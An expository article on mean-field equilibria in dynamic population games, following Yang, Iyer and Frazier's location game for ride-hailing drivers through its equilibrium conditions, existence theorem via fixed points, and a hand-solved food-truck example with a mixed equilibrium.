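# Proving that mean-field equilibria exist in dynamic population games: correspondences, arrival rates and the Fan-Glicksberg theorem

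## Large populations, stationary play and fixed points

A dynamic population game models very many anonymous agents who act over a long time. Each agent's state changes partly by chance, partly through the agent's own actions and partly through what the rest of the population does. Economists use such games to study firms entering and leaving an industry, and engineers use them to study shared resources such as roads, energy and bandwidth. The usual solution concept is the mean-field equilibrium. It consists of a strategy and aggregate quantities, such as the rate at which agents arrive at a location. The strategy must be optimal given the aggregates, and the aggregates must be the ones that result when everyone uses the strategy. The standard way to determine whether a particular game has such an equilibrium is to restate the definition as a search for a fixed point, which is a point that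 a certain map sends to itself.

Yang, Iyer and Frazier (2018) gave such a proof in *Mean Field Equilibria for Resource Competition in Spatial Settings* for agents who move between locations in search of a shared resource. Their leading example is ride-hailing drivers choosing a neighbourhood. Food trucks, fishermen and herders face a similar problem.

### Drivers choosing neighbourhoods

In a version of the game without time, ninety drivers choose between neighbourhood A, where riders spend $600 an hour, and neighbourhood B, where they spend $300. The drivers in each neighbourhood split its fares equally. If all ninety go to A, each earns $6.67 an hour, while a lone driver in B would earn $300. To choose well, each driver therefore has to guess where the other eighty-nine will go, and they are all guessing about one another in the same way. No driver gains by moving when sixty are in A and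 thirty are in B. Everyone then earns $10 an hour, and a driver who moved from A to B would earn 300/31, or $9.68.

The mover loses those 32 cents because the move itself adds to the crowd in B. With a hundred times as many drivers and a hundred times the fares, the same move costs a third of a cent. An agent in a large population can therefore take the going rate as given.

The model of Yang and colleagues adds time, randomness and turnover. The resource level at each location jumps at random among finitely many values. Each agent has a clock that rings at random times. At each ring, the agent collects a payoff that depends on the resource level and the number of agents at its location. The agent then leaves the game permanently with a small fixed probability. Otherwise, it decides whether to stay or move to another location chosen uniformly at random. Each agent who leaves is replaced by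 a new one at a random location.

The *state* of a location is the pair (z,n), where z is its resource level and n is the number of agents there. If z is 1 for a busy neighbourhood and 0 for a quiet one, a busy neighbourhood with three drivers is in state (1,3). A *strategy* ξ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Here ξ(z,n) is the probability of staying. A driver who always stays in a busy neighbourhood with up to three drivers, and stays with probability ½ when there are four, has ξ(1,3) = 1 and ξ(1,4) = ½.

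A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Suppose a busy neighbourhood turns quiet by the next day with probability ½ and a quiet one turns busy with probability ¼, whatever happened the week before. An *invariant distribution* π of a chain is a probability distribution over states that the random dynamics leave unchanged. In this example it puts ⅓ on busy and ⅔ on quiet, because tomorrow's probability of busy is then

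⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ¼ = ⅓,

the same as today's. Each neighbourhood goes on flipping between busy and quiet while the proportions stand still. Stationary play has this character: all agents keep to one strategy, the distribution of states does not move, and the individual agents move all the time.

*Discounting* means giving later payoffs less weight. In the location game it comes from mortality and not from impatience. If an agent remains in the game after each decision with survival probability γ, the agent lives to collect the ℓ-th payoff with probability γ^(ℓ−1). The preprint of the same article, *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings* (2018), uses this to write the expected lifetime payoff as

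E[ F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … ],

where F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on are the payoffs at successive decisions. An immortal agent who discounts by the factor γ would maximise exactly the same sum. With γ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 at every decision is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

A *best response* is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff given what everyone else does. A driver who expects a payoff of 12 from staying and 10 from leaving has one best response, which is to stay. If both options are worth 10, staying with any probability from 0 to 1 is a best response. Because of such ties, the existence proofs have to work with sets of best responses.

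### What a large population removes

The game is far harder to analyse with finitely many agents and locations, mainly because agents observe only their own location. A driver, for instance, sees the fares and the crowd in one neighbourhood. The usual solution concept for games with hidden information is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies each player's strategy and beliefs about everything unobserved after every possible history, and requires players to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. These beliefs would affect behaviour in the location game. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent who sees a rush of new arrivals should infer that resources elsewhere are probably poor, and so expect less from moving.

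The size of these beliefs is also an obstacle. In a case study of Manhattan, Yang and colleagues modelled 12 regions, about 4,800 taxi drivers and two levels of demand. Even if only the head-count and demand level in each region matter, the system has roughly 3 × 10³⁶ possible configurations, while a single region has fewer than 10,000. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, criticize solution concepts in which each player responds to the state of every other. They argue that as the number of players grows, computation becomes infeasible and it becomes hard to believe that anyone behaves that way.

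In a large population, independent fluctuations tend to cancel. If each of a city's 12 neighbourhoods is busy with probability ⅓, independently of the rest, the busy share typically strays from ⅓ by about 14 percentage points (one standard deviation). With 12,000 neighbourhoods, it strays by about 0.4 percentage points. An agent in the larger city therefore loses almost nothing by treating the distribution of conditions elsewhere as constant. The switching payoff V_sw, which is the expected payoff from moving to a random location, is then constant too, and the agent does not need to keep updating a belief about the rest of the city.

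This simplification requires the game to be anonymous, meaning that an agent's payoffs and transitions depend on how many others are in each state and not on who they are. Chance events must also be mostly private. A transit strike that hit every neighbourhood on the same day would not average out, however many neighbourhoods there were. Adlakha and colleagues add that no agent may be dominant, because others could not reasonably ignore the fluctuations of a rival with half the market. In the location game, one agent also visits many locations in a lifetime, which makes the locations correlated. Yang and colleagues argue by analogy with the law of large numbers that such effects should average out, but leave a rigorous proof to future work. Their existence theorem does not depend on that proof because it concerns the limiting model itself.

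Agents still interact strategically in the limit. The total number of agents grows without bound, but the average number per location, the agent density β, stays fixed. A driver therefore still shares a street with a few rivals whose arrivals and departures affect the driver. In most models of this kind, a single agent faces a constant population. Yang and colleagues instead analyse a game among the agents at one location and treat only the rest of the system as constant.

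### Optimality, consistency and the circle between them

A mean-field equilibrium must meet two requirements. *Optimality* means that, given the aggregates, no agent can do better than follow the equilibrium strategy. *Consistency* means that when everyone follows this strategy, it produces the aggregates the agents took as given. Neither is hard to meet alone, since one can solve an agent's decision problem for any fixed aggregates and work out the population's long-run behaviour for any fixed strategy. But the two must be solved together, because the best strategy depends on the aggregates, which in turn depend on the strategy.

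Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, describe the circular dependence between individual and mass behaviour using two maps. One takes the behaviour of the mass to an individual's optimal strategy, and the other takes that strategy to the mass behaviour it generates. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the composition of these maps.

The ninety drivers show what this looks like. Let x be the share of drivers in neighbourhood A, and let y be the probability with which a driver, taking x as given, chooses A. A *function* assigns to each x a single y. The best response is not a function, because at x = ⅔ both neighbourhoods pay $10 and every y will do. It is a *correspondence*, a map that assigns to each point a set of points:

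- B(x) = {1} if x < ⅔, since A pays more;
- B(x) = [0,1], the whole interval from 0 to 1, if x = ⅔;
- B(x) = {0} if x > ⅔, since B pays more.

If everyone chooses A with probability y, a share y of a large population ends up there, so consistency requires x = y. Optimality requires that y belong to B(x). Together, these conditions require that x belong to B(x), which means that x is a *fixed point* of the correspondence B.

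On a square with x along the bottom and y up the side, the graph of B starts at the top left corner, runs along the top edge to x = ⅔, drops vertically to the bottom edge, and follows that edge to the right-hand corner. The equilibrium is the only point where the graph crosses the diagonal x = y, at height ⅔ on the vertical drop.

The vertical drop is essential for an equilibrium to exist here. Suppose a rule sends all drivers to A whenever the two neighbourhoods pay the same. The correspondence becomes a function equal to 1 for x ≤ ⅔ and 0 for x > ⅔, and its graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it. The rule removes the equilibrium by keeping only one of the best responses at the tie.

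Repeatedly moving all drivers to their best response may also fail to find the fixed point. If half the drivers start in A, A pays more, so everyone's best response is A. Once everyone is in A, the best response is B, then A again, and the drivers keep switching indefinitely. The fixed point exists, but this procedure never reaches it, so a proof of existence needs another argument.

In the location game, more steps link a strategy to the best responses to it. A strategy determines a Markov chain for each location, the chain has an invariant distribution, that distribution determines the aggregates, and the aggregates determine the best responses. A strategy is also an infinite list of probabilities rather than a point in the square, because it needs one probability for every pair (z,n) and n has no upper limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers the square and similar finite-dimensional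 sets, so the proof instead uses an infinite-dimensional extension, the Fan-Glicksberg theorem.

### A short history of the models

Several fields developed this idea more or less separately and gave it different names. Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986) introduced anonymous sequential games in a working paper that became a journal article in 1988. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of agents' characteristics evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the theorem to populations subject to aggregate shocks.

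Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, models industries with constant turnover. According to figures Hopenhayn cites, more than forty per cent of manufacturing firms disappear over five years and new ones replace them. The model has a continuum of firms, each with its own randomly changing productivity. A firm exits when its productivity falls below a cutoff, and newcomers pay a cost to enter. In what Hopenhayn named a stationary equilibrium, total output, prices and the distribution of firm sizes all stay constant because entry, exit, growth and contraction offset one another. The location game has the same feature, with agents in place of firms.

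The term "mean field" comes from physics, where it refers to replacing the interactions among many particles with their average effect. Lasry and Lions (2006) started from Nash equilibria among N players in long-run stochastic problems and rigorously derived mean-field equations as N goes to infinity. Their survey *Mean field games* (2007) drew the analogy with statistical mechanics and presented examples from economics and finance. At about the same time, Huang and colleagues, starting from control engineering, developed a closely related theory called Nash certainty equivalence. Both groups worked largely in continuous time with differential equations.

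Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Population Games*, objected that those equations are tractable only in special cases. They used the term dynamic population game for a stationary mean-field game in discrete time with finitely many states and actions, and showed that its equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of a suitably constructed static game, so existence follows from a known result. More recently, Iijima and Oyama, in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, studied how well a continuum model approximates large finite populations in which new agents replace those who exit.

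### Why existence comes first

Papers in this field often state results about "the equilibrium". In the Manhattan case study, for instance, Yang and colleagues calculate that raising the platform's commission from 15 to 20 per cent would cut drivers' revenue by 5.88 per cent. That figure compares two equilibria, one for each commission rate, so it is meaningful only if both exist.

Existence is a practical worry because reasonable-looking models can lack an equilibrium. Adlakha and colleagues point out that a game may have a stationary equilibrium on every bounded set of states but none when the states are unbounded. If a firm always gains by growing larger, firms drift upwards without limit and the population never settles into a long-run distribution, so firms have no constant aggregates to respond to. A computer search can hide this problem because it has to cut off the state space at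 some finite size, which stops the drift.

Yang and colleagues proved that the location game has a mean-field equilibrium for every agent density and every rate at which agents make decisions, provided that the resource can jump from any level to any other. Payoffs must also be nonnegative, be positive in at least one state, and shrink to zero as a location fills up.

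## The equilibrium conditions in a game with arrivals and departures

Yang and colleagues model a single location where agents arrive, stay for a while and leave. They represent the rest of the city by only two numbers: the arrival rate κ, which is the average number of agents who reach the location per unit of time, and the switching payoff V_sw, which an agent collects on leaving. Both are arbitrary inputs at first. The equilibrium conditions then fix them so that the location could be one of many identical locations that exchange agents.

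### One location

The resource level is a continuous-time Markov chain with finitely many values. It jumps from level z to another level y at rate μ_zy, so the probability of that jump within a short time h is about μ_zy × h. In the Manhattan case study, Yang and colleagues used rain as a stand-in for high demand. From weather records they estimated a rate of 1/3.86 per day for the jump from normal to high demand and 1/1.93 per day for the jump back. A normal spell therefore lasts 3.86 days on average and a high one 1.93 days, so demand is high a third of the time. The agents' actions do not affect these rates. This assumption suits rain, but it excludes resources such as a fishing ground that empties as more boats work it.

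Agents arrive at the location according to a Poisson process with rate κ. The probability of an arrival within a short time h is about κh, regardless of what happened before. The arrivals include agents who switch from other locations and newcomers who replace those who have left the game permanently.

Each agent's clock rings at rate λ, and at each ring the agent receives a payoff F(z,n), where n includes the agent itself. The agent remains in the game after each ring with probability γ, so its average time in the game is 1/(λ(1 − γ)). In the Manhattan study, λ is one decision per day and γ is 0.995, so the average is 200 days.

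The payoff F tends to zero as a location fills up, but it need not fall steadily. An online community can be dull with too few participants and unpleasant with too many, so F may rise before it falls. If agents split a fixed resource equally, F(z,n) = f(z)/n for some function f. For Manhattan, Yang and colleagues instead let F fall with the square root of n, reasoning that more drivers make more trips possible.

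To remain at the location after a ring, an agent must both survive and choose to stay, which happens with probability γξ(z,n). Each ring therefore removes the agent from the location with probability 1 − γξ(z,n), and n agents together depart at rate

λn(1 − γξ(z,n)).

Of 400 drivers in a Manhattan region, 2 a day depart if all choose to stay, 201 if each chooses to stay with probability ½, and 400 if all choose to leave.

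When everyone uses ξ, the state (z,n) thus changes in three ways:

- to (y,n) at rate μ_zy, when the resource level jumps;
- to (z,n+1) at rate κ, when an agent arrives;
- to (z,n−1) at rate λn(1 − γξ(z,n)), when an agent departs.

For each ξ and κ, this Markov chain has exactly one invariant distribution π. Under π, the probability that flows out of each state per unit of time equals the probability that flows in:

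π(z,n) [κ + Σ μ_zy + λn(1 − γξ(z,n))] = κπ(z,n−1) + Σ μ_yz π(y,n) + λ(n+1)(1 − γξ(z,n+1)) π(z,n+1).

Both sums run over the levels y other than z, and the first term on the right is absent when n = 0.

### When to stay and when to leave

Now single out one agent and suppose that all the others, present and future, use ξ. The agent faces an *optimal stopping problem*: it collects payoffs for as long as it stays, and if it survives the decision to leave, it receives V_sw once and nothing more. Let V(z,n) be the agent's expected payoff at the moment its clock rings, before it collects anything. Let the continuation payoff V_st(z,n) be its expected payoff just after it has chosen to stay and has survived. *Bellman equations* express the value of one decision through the value of the next, and here they are

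V(z,n) = F(z,n) + γ max{V_st(z,n), V_sw},

V_st(z,n) = E[ V(Z_τ, N_τ) | z, n ],

where τ is the time of the agent's next ring and (Z_τ, N_τ) is the state of the location at that time. If a driver collects 3 now and expects 12 from staying and 10 from leaving, then with γ = 0.95 the value of the decision is 3 + 0.95 × 12 = 14.4. Leaving would bring it down to 12.5.

The expectation in the second equation contains the agent's rivals. Before the agent's clock rings, another agent may arrive, the resource level may jump or a rival may depart. Weighting each possible next event by its rate gives

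V_st(z,n) = [ λV(z,n) + κV_st(z,n+1) + Σ μ_zy V_st(y,n) + d V_st(z,n−1) ] / [ λ + κ + Σ μ_zy + d ],

with d = λ(n−1)(1 − γξ(z,n)). The factor is n − 1 and not n because the agent cannot leave before its own clock rings. Yang and colleagues count departures this way in the appendix of the preprint. Take four drivers in a busy neighbourhood, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.95. If the driver's three rivals leave whenever their clocks ring, d is 3. If they always choose to stay, d is 0.15. When payoffs fall with crowding, staying is worth more to the driver in the first case, because the street is about to empty.

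Both options follow the same payoff F(z,n) and carry the same factor γ, so the choice depends only on how V_st compares with V_sw. A strategy ζ is optimal exactly when

- ζ(z,n) = 1 wherever V_st(z,n) > V_sw;
- ζ(z,n) = 0 wherever V_st(z,n) < V_sw;
- ζ(z,n) is any number from 0 to 1 wherever V_st(z,n) = V_sw.

Yang and colleagues write OPT(ξ, κ, V_sw) for the set of all such strategies. An agent can mix at a tie without lowering its own payoff, and can choose a different probability in each tied state. But if all agents change their probability of staying in a tied state, the departure rate there changes, which changes π and the continuation payoffs, so the tie may disappear. In an equilibrium with mixing, the probabilities must therefore preserve the tie.

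### The three conditions

Fix the agent density β. A mean-field equilibrium consists of a strategy ξ, an arrival rate κ and a switching payoff V_sw that satisfy

1. ξ ∈ OPT(ξ, κ, V_sw);
2. V_sw = Σ π(z,n) V_st(z,n+1);
3. Σ n π(z,n) = β.

The sums run over all states, and π is the invariant distribution that ξ and κ produce.

The first condition requires that, when the others follow ξ, an agent can do no better than by following ξ too, even if it may use a rule that depends on everything it has ever seen. Suppose the condition failed because drivers following ξ left a busy neighbourhood with three drivers although staying was worth more. With κ above zero, every state occurs sooner or later, so drivers would reach that neighbourhood and stay. The distribution π would then be wrong, because it was computed on the assumption that they leave.

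The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected payoff of an agent who arrives at a location in its steady state. If n agents are already there, the arrival raises the number to n + 1. The formula uses V_st rather than V because a new arrival, like an agent who has just decided to stay, has to wait for a ring before collecting anything. The states are weighted by π because, when arrivals are Poisson, the fraction of arrivals who find the location in a given state equals the fraction of time the location spends in that state. *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* proves this assuming only that the observed process cannot anticipate future arrivals.

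Agents already at a location see a different number of agents, on average, than new arrivals do. If half of all locations hold four agents and the other half are empty, a new arrival finds two agents on average, while every resident is at a location with four. Averaging over residents would therefore give the wrong value for moving.

Suppose the second condition failed, with V_sw equal to 12 when an arrival is worth 10. A driver with a continuation payoff of 11 would leave and lose 1 on average. The single-location model would still make sense if the 12 came from elsewhere, such as a job outside the city, but then the drivers would not be moving to a neighbourhood like the one they left. Yang and colleagues expect that in a large finite city, the agents' own movements would equalise the value of switching across locations. A model of one location has no such mechanism, so they impose the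 equation. V_sw cannot be computed directly from the other quantities in it, because V_st depends on V_sw through the maximum in the Bellman equation.

The third condition requires the average number of agents per location to equal β, and for each strategy exactly one κ satisfies it. In the Manhattan study β is 400, so an arrival rate that produced an average of 500 drivers per region would require a quarter more drivers than there are. Requiring arrivals to balance departures would not determine κ, because they balance for every κ, however crowded the city is. In its steady state a location loses agents as fast as it gains them. Across the city, each departure also produces one arrival, either of the agent who switched locations or of the newcomer who replaces an agent who left the game.

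### Relation to other equilibrium concepts

A mean-field equilibrium replaces the beliefs in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with a single number, V_sw, so it is not, in general, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the finite game. Agents in that game remember the resource level and the number of agents at every location they have visited, and ignoring this information lowers an agent's payoff, even if only slightly.

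With κ and V_sw held fixed, the first condition alone describes a *Markov perfect equilibrium* at the location. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define this as an equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the part of the past that still affects payoffs, and remain best responses after every history. They point out that such strategies exclude behaviour in which each player responds to some variable only because the others do. For example, they would exclude a custom that the latest driver to arrive is the first to leave, since the order of arrival does not affect fares. Their existence result does not carry over directly, because it concerns a fixed list of players who move in discrete periods, while the players at a location keep changing and move at random times.

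A Markov perfect equilibrium at one location need not be part of a mean-field equilibrium. Suppose the largest possible payoff is 1, γ is 0.95 and V_sw is 25. An agent who stays for another decision can expect at most 1 + 0.95 × 25 = 24.75, which is less than the 25 from switching. Everyone therefore leaves at the first opportunity, and this is a Markov perfect equilibrium. But an agent who arrives at the location can also expect at most 24.75, so the location cannot give a switching agent 25, and the second condition fails for every arrival rate.

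Because of the first condition, the unit of analysis is a game at one location and not one agent's decision problem. In Hopenhayn's industry model, a firm that knows the price can work out when to exit without considering what any particular rival will do. A driver who knows κ and V_sw still has to consider the three other drivers on the street, whose plans enter through d. This makes an equilibrium harder to find, because one still has to solve the game after finding the right aggregates. Yang and colleagues reached the single-location formulation in stages, describing a set of locations in the abstract of their 2016 version and a single location in the abstract of the 2018 article.

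### The existence theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in Theorem 3.1 of their preprint, which is Theorem 1 of the published article. They assume that the resource has finitely many levels, that μ_zy > 0 for every pair of different levels, that 0 < γ < 1, and that F is nonnegative, is positive somewhere and tends to zero as n grows. Then for every decision rate λ > 0 and every agent density β > 0, there is a mean-field equilibrium (ξ, κ, V_sw) in which ξ(z,n) = 0 for every z and all sufficiently large n. This means that agents at a sufficiently crowded location leave when they get to decide, whatever its resource level.

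The theorem places no limits on how crowded the city is or how fast demand changes. Its assumption about the resource is somewhat restrictive, because it excludes demand that must pass through a middle level to fall from high to low. Survival must also be uncertain, because if γ were 1 and agents always chose to stay, the departure rate λn(1 − γξ(z,n)) would be zero, and the crowd would grow without limit instead of settling into an invariant distribution.

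The assumption that F vanishes in a crowd is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium. If every decision gave a reward of 1 regardless of the state, then with γ = 0.95 both staying and leaving would be worth 20 everywhere. Every strategy would then be optimal and would form an equilibrium with the matching κ and V_sw = 20. Because the assumption makes crowded locations unattractive, the proof can restrict its search to strategies that leave them.

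If F also never rises with n, Yang and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists in *threshold strategies*. Such a strategy has one number x_z for each resource level, and m is x_z rounded down to a whole number. The agent stays if fewer than m agents are present, stays with probability x_z − m if exactly m are present, and leaves if more than m are present. With x₁ = 4.5, a driver stays in a busy neighbourhood with up to three drivers, stays with probability ½ when there are four, and leaves when there are five or more. In the Manhattan study, two such numbers describe the whole strategy. When F rises before it falls, one threshold per level may not be enough, because members may want to leave a community that is either nearly empty or overcrowded.

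The theorem assumes that all locations are alike and that agents who switch cannot choose where they go. Yang and colleagues state that the proof extends, with minor changes, to cities where agents choose which of several types of location to move to, but they omit the details.

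## A small game solved by hand

The location game can be solved with a pocket calculator when there is one resource level and at most two agents at a location can earn anything. The following example is not from a published source, but all its numbers follow from the three equilibrium conditions.

Let λ = 1, γ = ½ and β = 1, so that agents decide once per unit of time on average, survive each decision with probability ½, and number one per location on average. With a single resource level the state of a location is just n, and the payoffs are

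F(1) = 1, F(2) = 0.72, and F(n) = 0 for n ≥ 3.

The agents could be food trucks choosing among small squares. At each decision, a truck earns 1 if it is alone in its square, 0.72 if it shares the square with one other truck, and nothing if there are three or more, because they get in one another's way.

It seems clear that an agent should stay when it is alone and leave when three or more agents are present. The choice is harder when there are two, so let q be the probability of staying in that case. Then ξ(1) = 1, ξ(2) = q and ξ(n) = 0 for n ≥ 3. The two pure rules are q = 0, where an agent leaves a location it shares with one other, and q = 1, where it stays.

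### The arrival rate for each q

The number of agents at a location goes up by one at rate κ. It goes down by one at rate n(1 − ½ξ(n)), which is ½ when n = 1, 2 − q when n = 2, and n when n ≥ 3. In the steady state, moves from n − 1 to n are as frequent as moves back, so κπ(n−1) equals π(n) times the departure rate at n. Applying this repeatedly gives

π(1) = 2κ π(0), and π(n) = [4/(2 − q)] (κⁿ/n!) π(0) for n ≥ 2.

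The average number of agents must be 1, which means that the average of n − 1 must be 0. Empty locations contribute −π(0) to that average, locations with one agent contribute nothing, and the rest contribute (n − 1)π(n) each. Dividing by π(0) gives

1 = [4/(2 − q)] Σ (n − 1)κⁿ/n!, summed over n ≥ 2.

The sum equals 1 − e^κ(1 − κ), so the density condition becomes

e^κ(1 − κ) = (2 + q)/4.

As κ goes from 0 to 1, the left-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the equation has exactly one solution κ for each q. The solution is about 0.768 for q = 0 and 0.580 for q = 1. Arrivals are rarer when q = 1 because agents move less.

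### If everyone leaves a shared location

Suppose first that q = 0, and consider one agent. Any companion is at a location with at least two agents, so the companion leaves as soon as its own clock rings. By time t, each original companion has left with probability u = 1 − e^(−t). The number of newcomers still present at time t has a Poisson distribution with mean κu. An agent who starts in a group of n, including the agent itself, is therefore alone at time t with probability u^(n−1)e^(−κu).

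What matters is whether the agent is alone when its own clock next rings. The time of that ring has density e^(−t), and since du = e^(−t)dt, the probability is

∫ u^(n−1) e^(−κu) du, taken over u from 0 to 1.

With κ = 0.768 this is 0.698 for an agent who starts alone and 0.305 for an agent who starts with one companion.

The agent has exactly one companion at the ring in two cases. Either one of the original companions remains and no newcomer does, or all the original companions have gone and one newcomer is present. The probability of this is

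∫ [(n − 1)(1 − u)u^(n−2) + κuⁿ] e^(−κu) du,

over the same range. An agent who has just arrived finds 0, 1, 2 or more agents already there with probabilities 0.302, 0.464, 0.178 and 0.056, so its chances are a weighted average.

| Agent's position now | Alone at next decision | With one companion | With two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.698 | 0.234 | 0.068 |
| With one companion | 0.305 | 0.539 | 0.156 |
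| Just arriving somewhere | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.214 |

The rule tells the agent to leave when it has company. At its next decision it thus has 1 + ½V_st(1) if alone, 0.72 + ½V_sw with one companion, and ½V_sw with more. The value equations are

V_st(1) = 0.698(1 + ½V_st(1)) + 0.234(0.72 + ½V_sw) + 0.068(½V_sw),

V_st(2) = 0.305(1 + ½V_st(1)) + 0.539(0.72 + ½V_sw) + 0.156(½V_sw),

V_sw = 0.393(1 + ½V_st(1)) + 0.393(0.72 + ½V_sw) + 0.214(½V_sw).

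The first and third determine V_st(1) = 1.665 and V_sw = 1.441, and the second then gives V_st(2) = 1.447.

We can check V_sw independently. Each location loses agents to mortality at rate ½ on average, and each newcomer who replaces one expects to earn V_sw over a lifetime. So ½V_sw must equal the total payoff per location per unit of time, which is π(1) + 2 × 0.72 × π(2) = 0.464 + 0.257 = 0.720. Doubling this gives 1.441 again.

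Since 1.447 exceeds 1.441, an agent with one companion does better to stay, although the rule is to leave. Its companion is about to leave, so the agent has a fair chance of having the square to itself. The rule q = 0 is therefore not a best response to itself.

### If everyone stays with one companion

Now suppose that q = 1. A companion in a group of two no longer leaves by choice. It departs only if it dies, at rate ½ rather than 1, so the integrals above no longer give the agent's chances directly. The one-step equations still apply:

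(1 + κ)V_st(1) = 1 + ½V_st(1) + κV_st(2),

(1 + κ + ½)V_st(2) = 0.72 + ½V_sw + κV_st(3) + ½V_st(1).

As before, the term 0.72 + ½V_sw values the singled-out agent as if it leaves when it has one companion, while everyone else stays.

The integrals help with V_st(3). As long as three or more agents are present, the companions depart at their first ring, exactly as they did when q = 0. An agent who starts among three therefore sees the number fall to two before its own clock rings with probability 0.217/0.343 = 0.633, the ratio of the integrals for n = 3 and n = 2 at κ = 0.580. If this happens it has V_st(2), and otherwise it earns nothing at the ring and leaves with ½V_sw. Hence

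V_st(3) = 0.633 V_st(2) + 0.367(½V_sw).

The same reasoning applies to larger n. Averaging over what a newcomer finds completes the system of equations, and the solution is V_st(1) = 1.689, V_st(2) = 1.420, V_st(3) = 1.162 and V_sw = 1.432.

Leaving is now better by 0.012. An agent with one companion has a 0.207 chance of being alone at its next decision, compared with 0.305 when q = 0. Moving is also worth less than before, because newcomers more often end up sharing, but the value of staying with a companion has fallen further.

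Both comparisons are calculated assuming that the agent leaves. If we assume instead that it stays, V_st(2) and V_sw become 1.450 and 1.443 for q = 0, and 1.414 and 1.427 for q = 1. V_st(2) is still larger for q = 0 and V_sw is still larger for q = 1, so neither pure rule is a best response to itself.

Under either rule, an agent who deviates gains less than one per cent of its expected lifetime payoff. Both rules could therefore count as approximate equilibria, but the definition of an exact equilibrium requires that no agent can gain by deviating.

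### No other pure rule works

Infinitely many other pure rules exist, such as staying among up to three agents or up to ten. A lemma from Yang and colleagues can be used to exclude them. They prove that if payoffs never rise with crowding, V_st(n) never rises with n, whatever strategy the other agents use. Their proof compares two copies of a location driven by shared randomness, arranged so that the copy that starts with more agents always has at least as many as the other. An agent in the emptier copy then collects at least as much at every decision as one in the fuller copy.

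Suppose that staying among three were worth at least as much as leaving, so that V_st(3) ≥ V_sw. Let d be the total rate at which the agent's two companions depart, which is at most 2. Because F(3) = 0, the one-step equation is

(1 + κ + d)V_st(3) = ½V_st(3) + κV_st(4) + dV_st(2).

By the lemma, V_st(4) ≤ V_st(3). Replacing V_st(4) with V_st(3) and rearranging gives V_st(2) ≥ (1 + 1/(2d))V_st(3). So V_st(2) is at least 1.25V_sw, and by the lemma so is V_st(1).

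Now consider an agent arriving at a random location. If it finds nobody or one agent there, it expects at least 1.25V_sw. If it finds two, it expects at least V_sw, and if it finds more, it expects at least ½V_sw, because it can leave at its first decision. The average has to be exactly V_sw. The gains in the first case therefore cannot outweigh the losses in the last, which requires

¼ P(n ≤ 1) ≤ ½ P(n ≥ 3), or P(n ≤ 1) ≤ 2P(n ≥ 3).

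But the average number of agents per location is 1. Locations with three or more agents are at least two above this average, locations with two are one above it, and only empty locations, which are one below it, can offset them. So P(n = 0) must be at least P(n = 2) + 2P(n ≥ 3), which is strictly more than 2P(n ≥ 3). The two statements contradict each other, so V_st(3) < V_sw.

An agent among three or more therefore always leaves in equilibrium. A lone agent always stays, because V_st(1) is greater than V_sw. To see this, note that V_sw is an average of V_st(1), V_st(2), V_st(3) and so on. Since V_st(3) is below this average, the largest value, V_st(1), must be above it. Every equilibrium thus has the form assumed at the start, and only q remains to be determined.

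Raising F(2) makes staying with one companion more attractive relative to moving, because an agent who shares a location now is more likely than a new arrival to be in a group of two at its next decision. For q = 0, the probabilities are 0.539 and 0.393, as shown in the table above. So for each q there is a value of F(2) at which staying and leaving are worth the same. Agents stay if F(2) is above this value and leave if it is below.

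| q used by everyone | κ | F(2) at which staying and leaving tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.768 | 0.678 |
| 0.25 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.636 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.772 |

If F(2) is at most 0.678, leaving is a best response when everyone leaves, so q = 0 is an equilibrium. If F(2) is at least 0.772 (and at most 1, as the lemma requires), q = 1 is an equilibrium. Between 0.678 and 0.772, the game has no pure equilibrium. The payoff of 0.72 is near the middle of this range.

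### The mixed equilibrium

For F(2) = 0.72, the tie occurs at q = 0.449, where κ = 0.694 and V_sw = 1.435. The continuation payoffs from staying are V_st(1) = 1.67, V_st(2) = 1.435 and V_st(3) = 1.17. A lone agent therefore strictly prefers to stay, and an agent in a group of three strictly prefers to leave. An agent with one companion is indifferent, so staying with probability 0.449 is optimal. This strategy is x = 2.449 in the threshold notation of Yang and colleagues.

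In this equilibrium, about 31 per cent of locations are empty, 44 per cent have one agent, 20 per cent have two and 5 per cent have more. Agents at a location together earn 0.436 + 1.44 × 0.195 = 0.717 per unit of time, and twice this is again V_sw.

This is the only probability that leaves an agent who shares a location indifferent between staying and moving. Staying would become worse than moving if all agents stayed a little more often, because companions would take longer to leave, and better if they stayed a little less often.

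The graph of a single agent's best responses against q has the same shape as the graph for the ninety drivers choosing between two neighbourhoods. The best response drops from 1 to 0 at q = 0.449, a vertical segment joins the two values, and the diagonal crosses the graph once, on that segment.

The jump is harder to find here than it was for the drivers, where the fares alone determined its position. Changing q alters how long companions stay, how often newcomers arrive and the value of moving.

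*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) distinguishes behavioural policies, under which each agent randomises afresh at every decision, from mixed policies, under which each agent draws one deterministic rule at the start and follows it forever. A strategy ξ in the location game is behavioural, so every agent with one companion stays with probability 0.449 at each decision. If 44.9 per cent of agents instead always stayed with one companion and the rest always left, the stayers would remain in groups of two for longer and make up more than 44.9 per cent of the agents in those groups. The groups would then break up more slowly than at rate 2 − q, and the calculation above would no longer hold.

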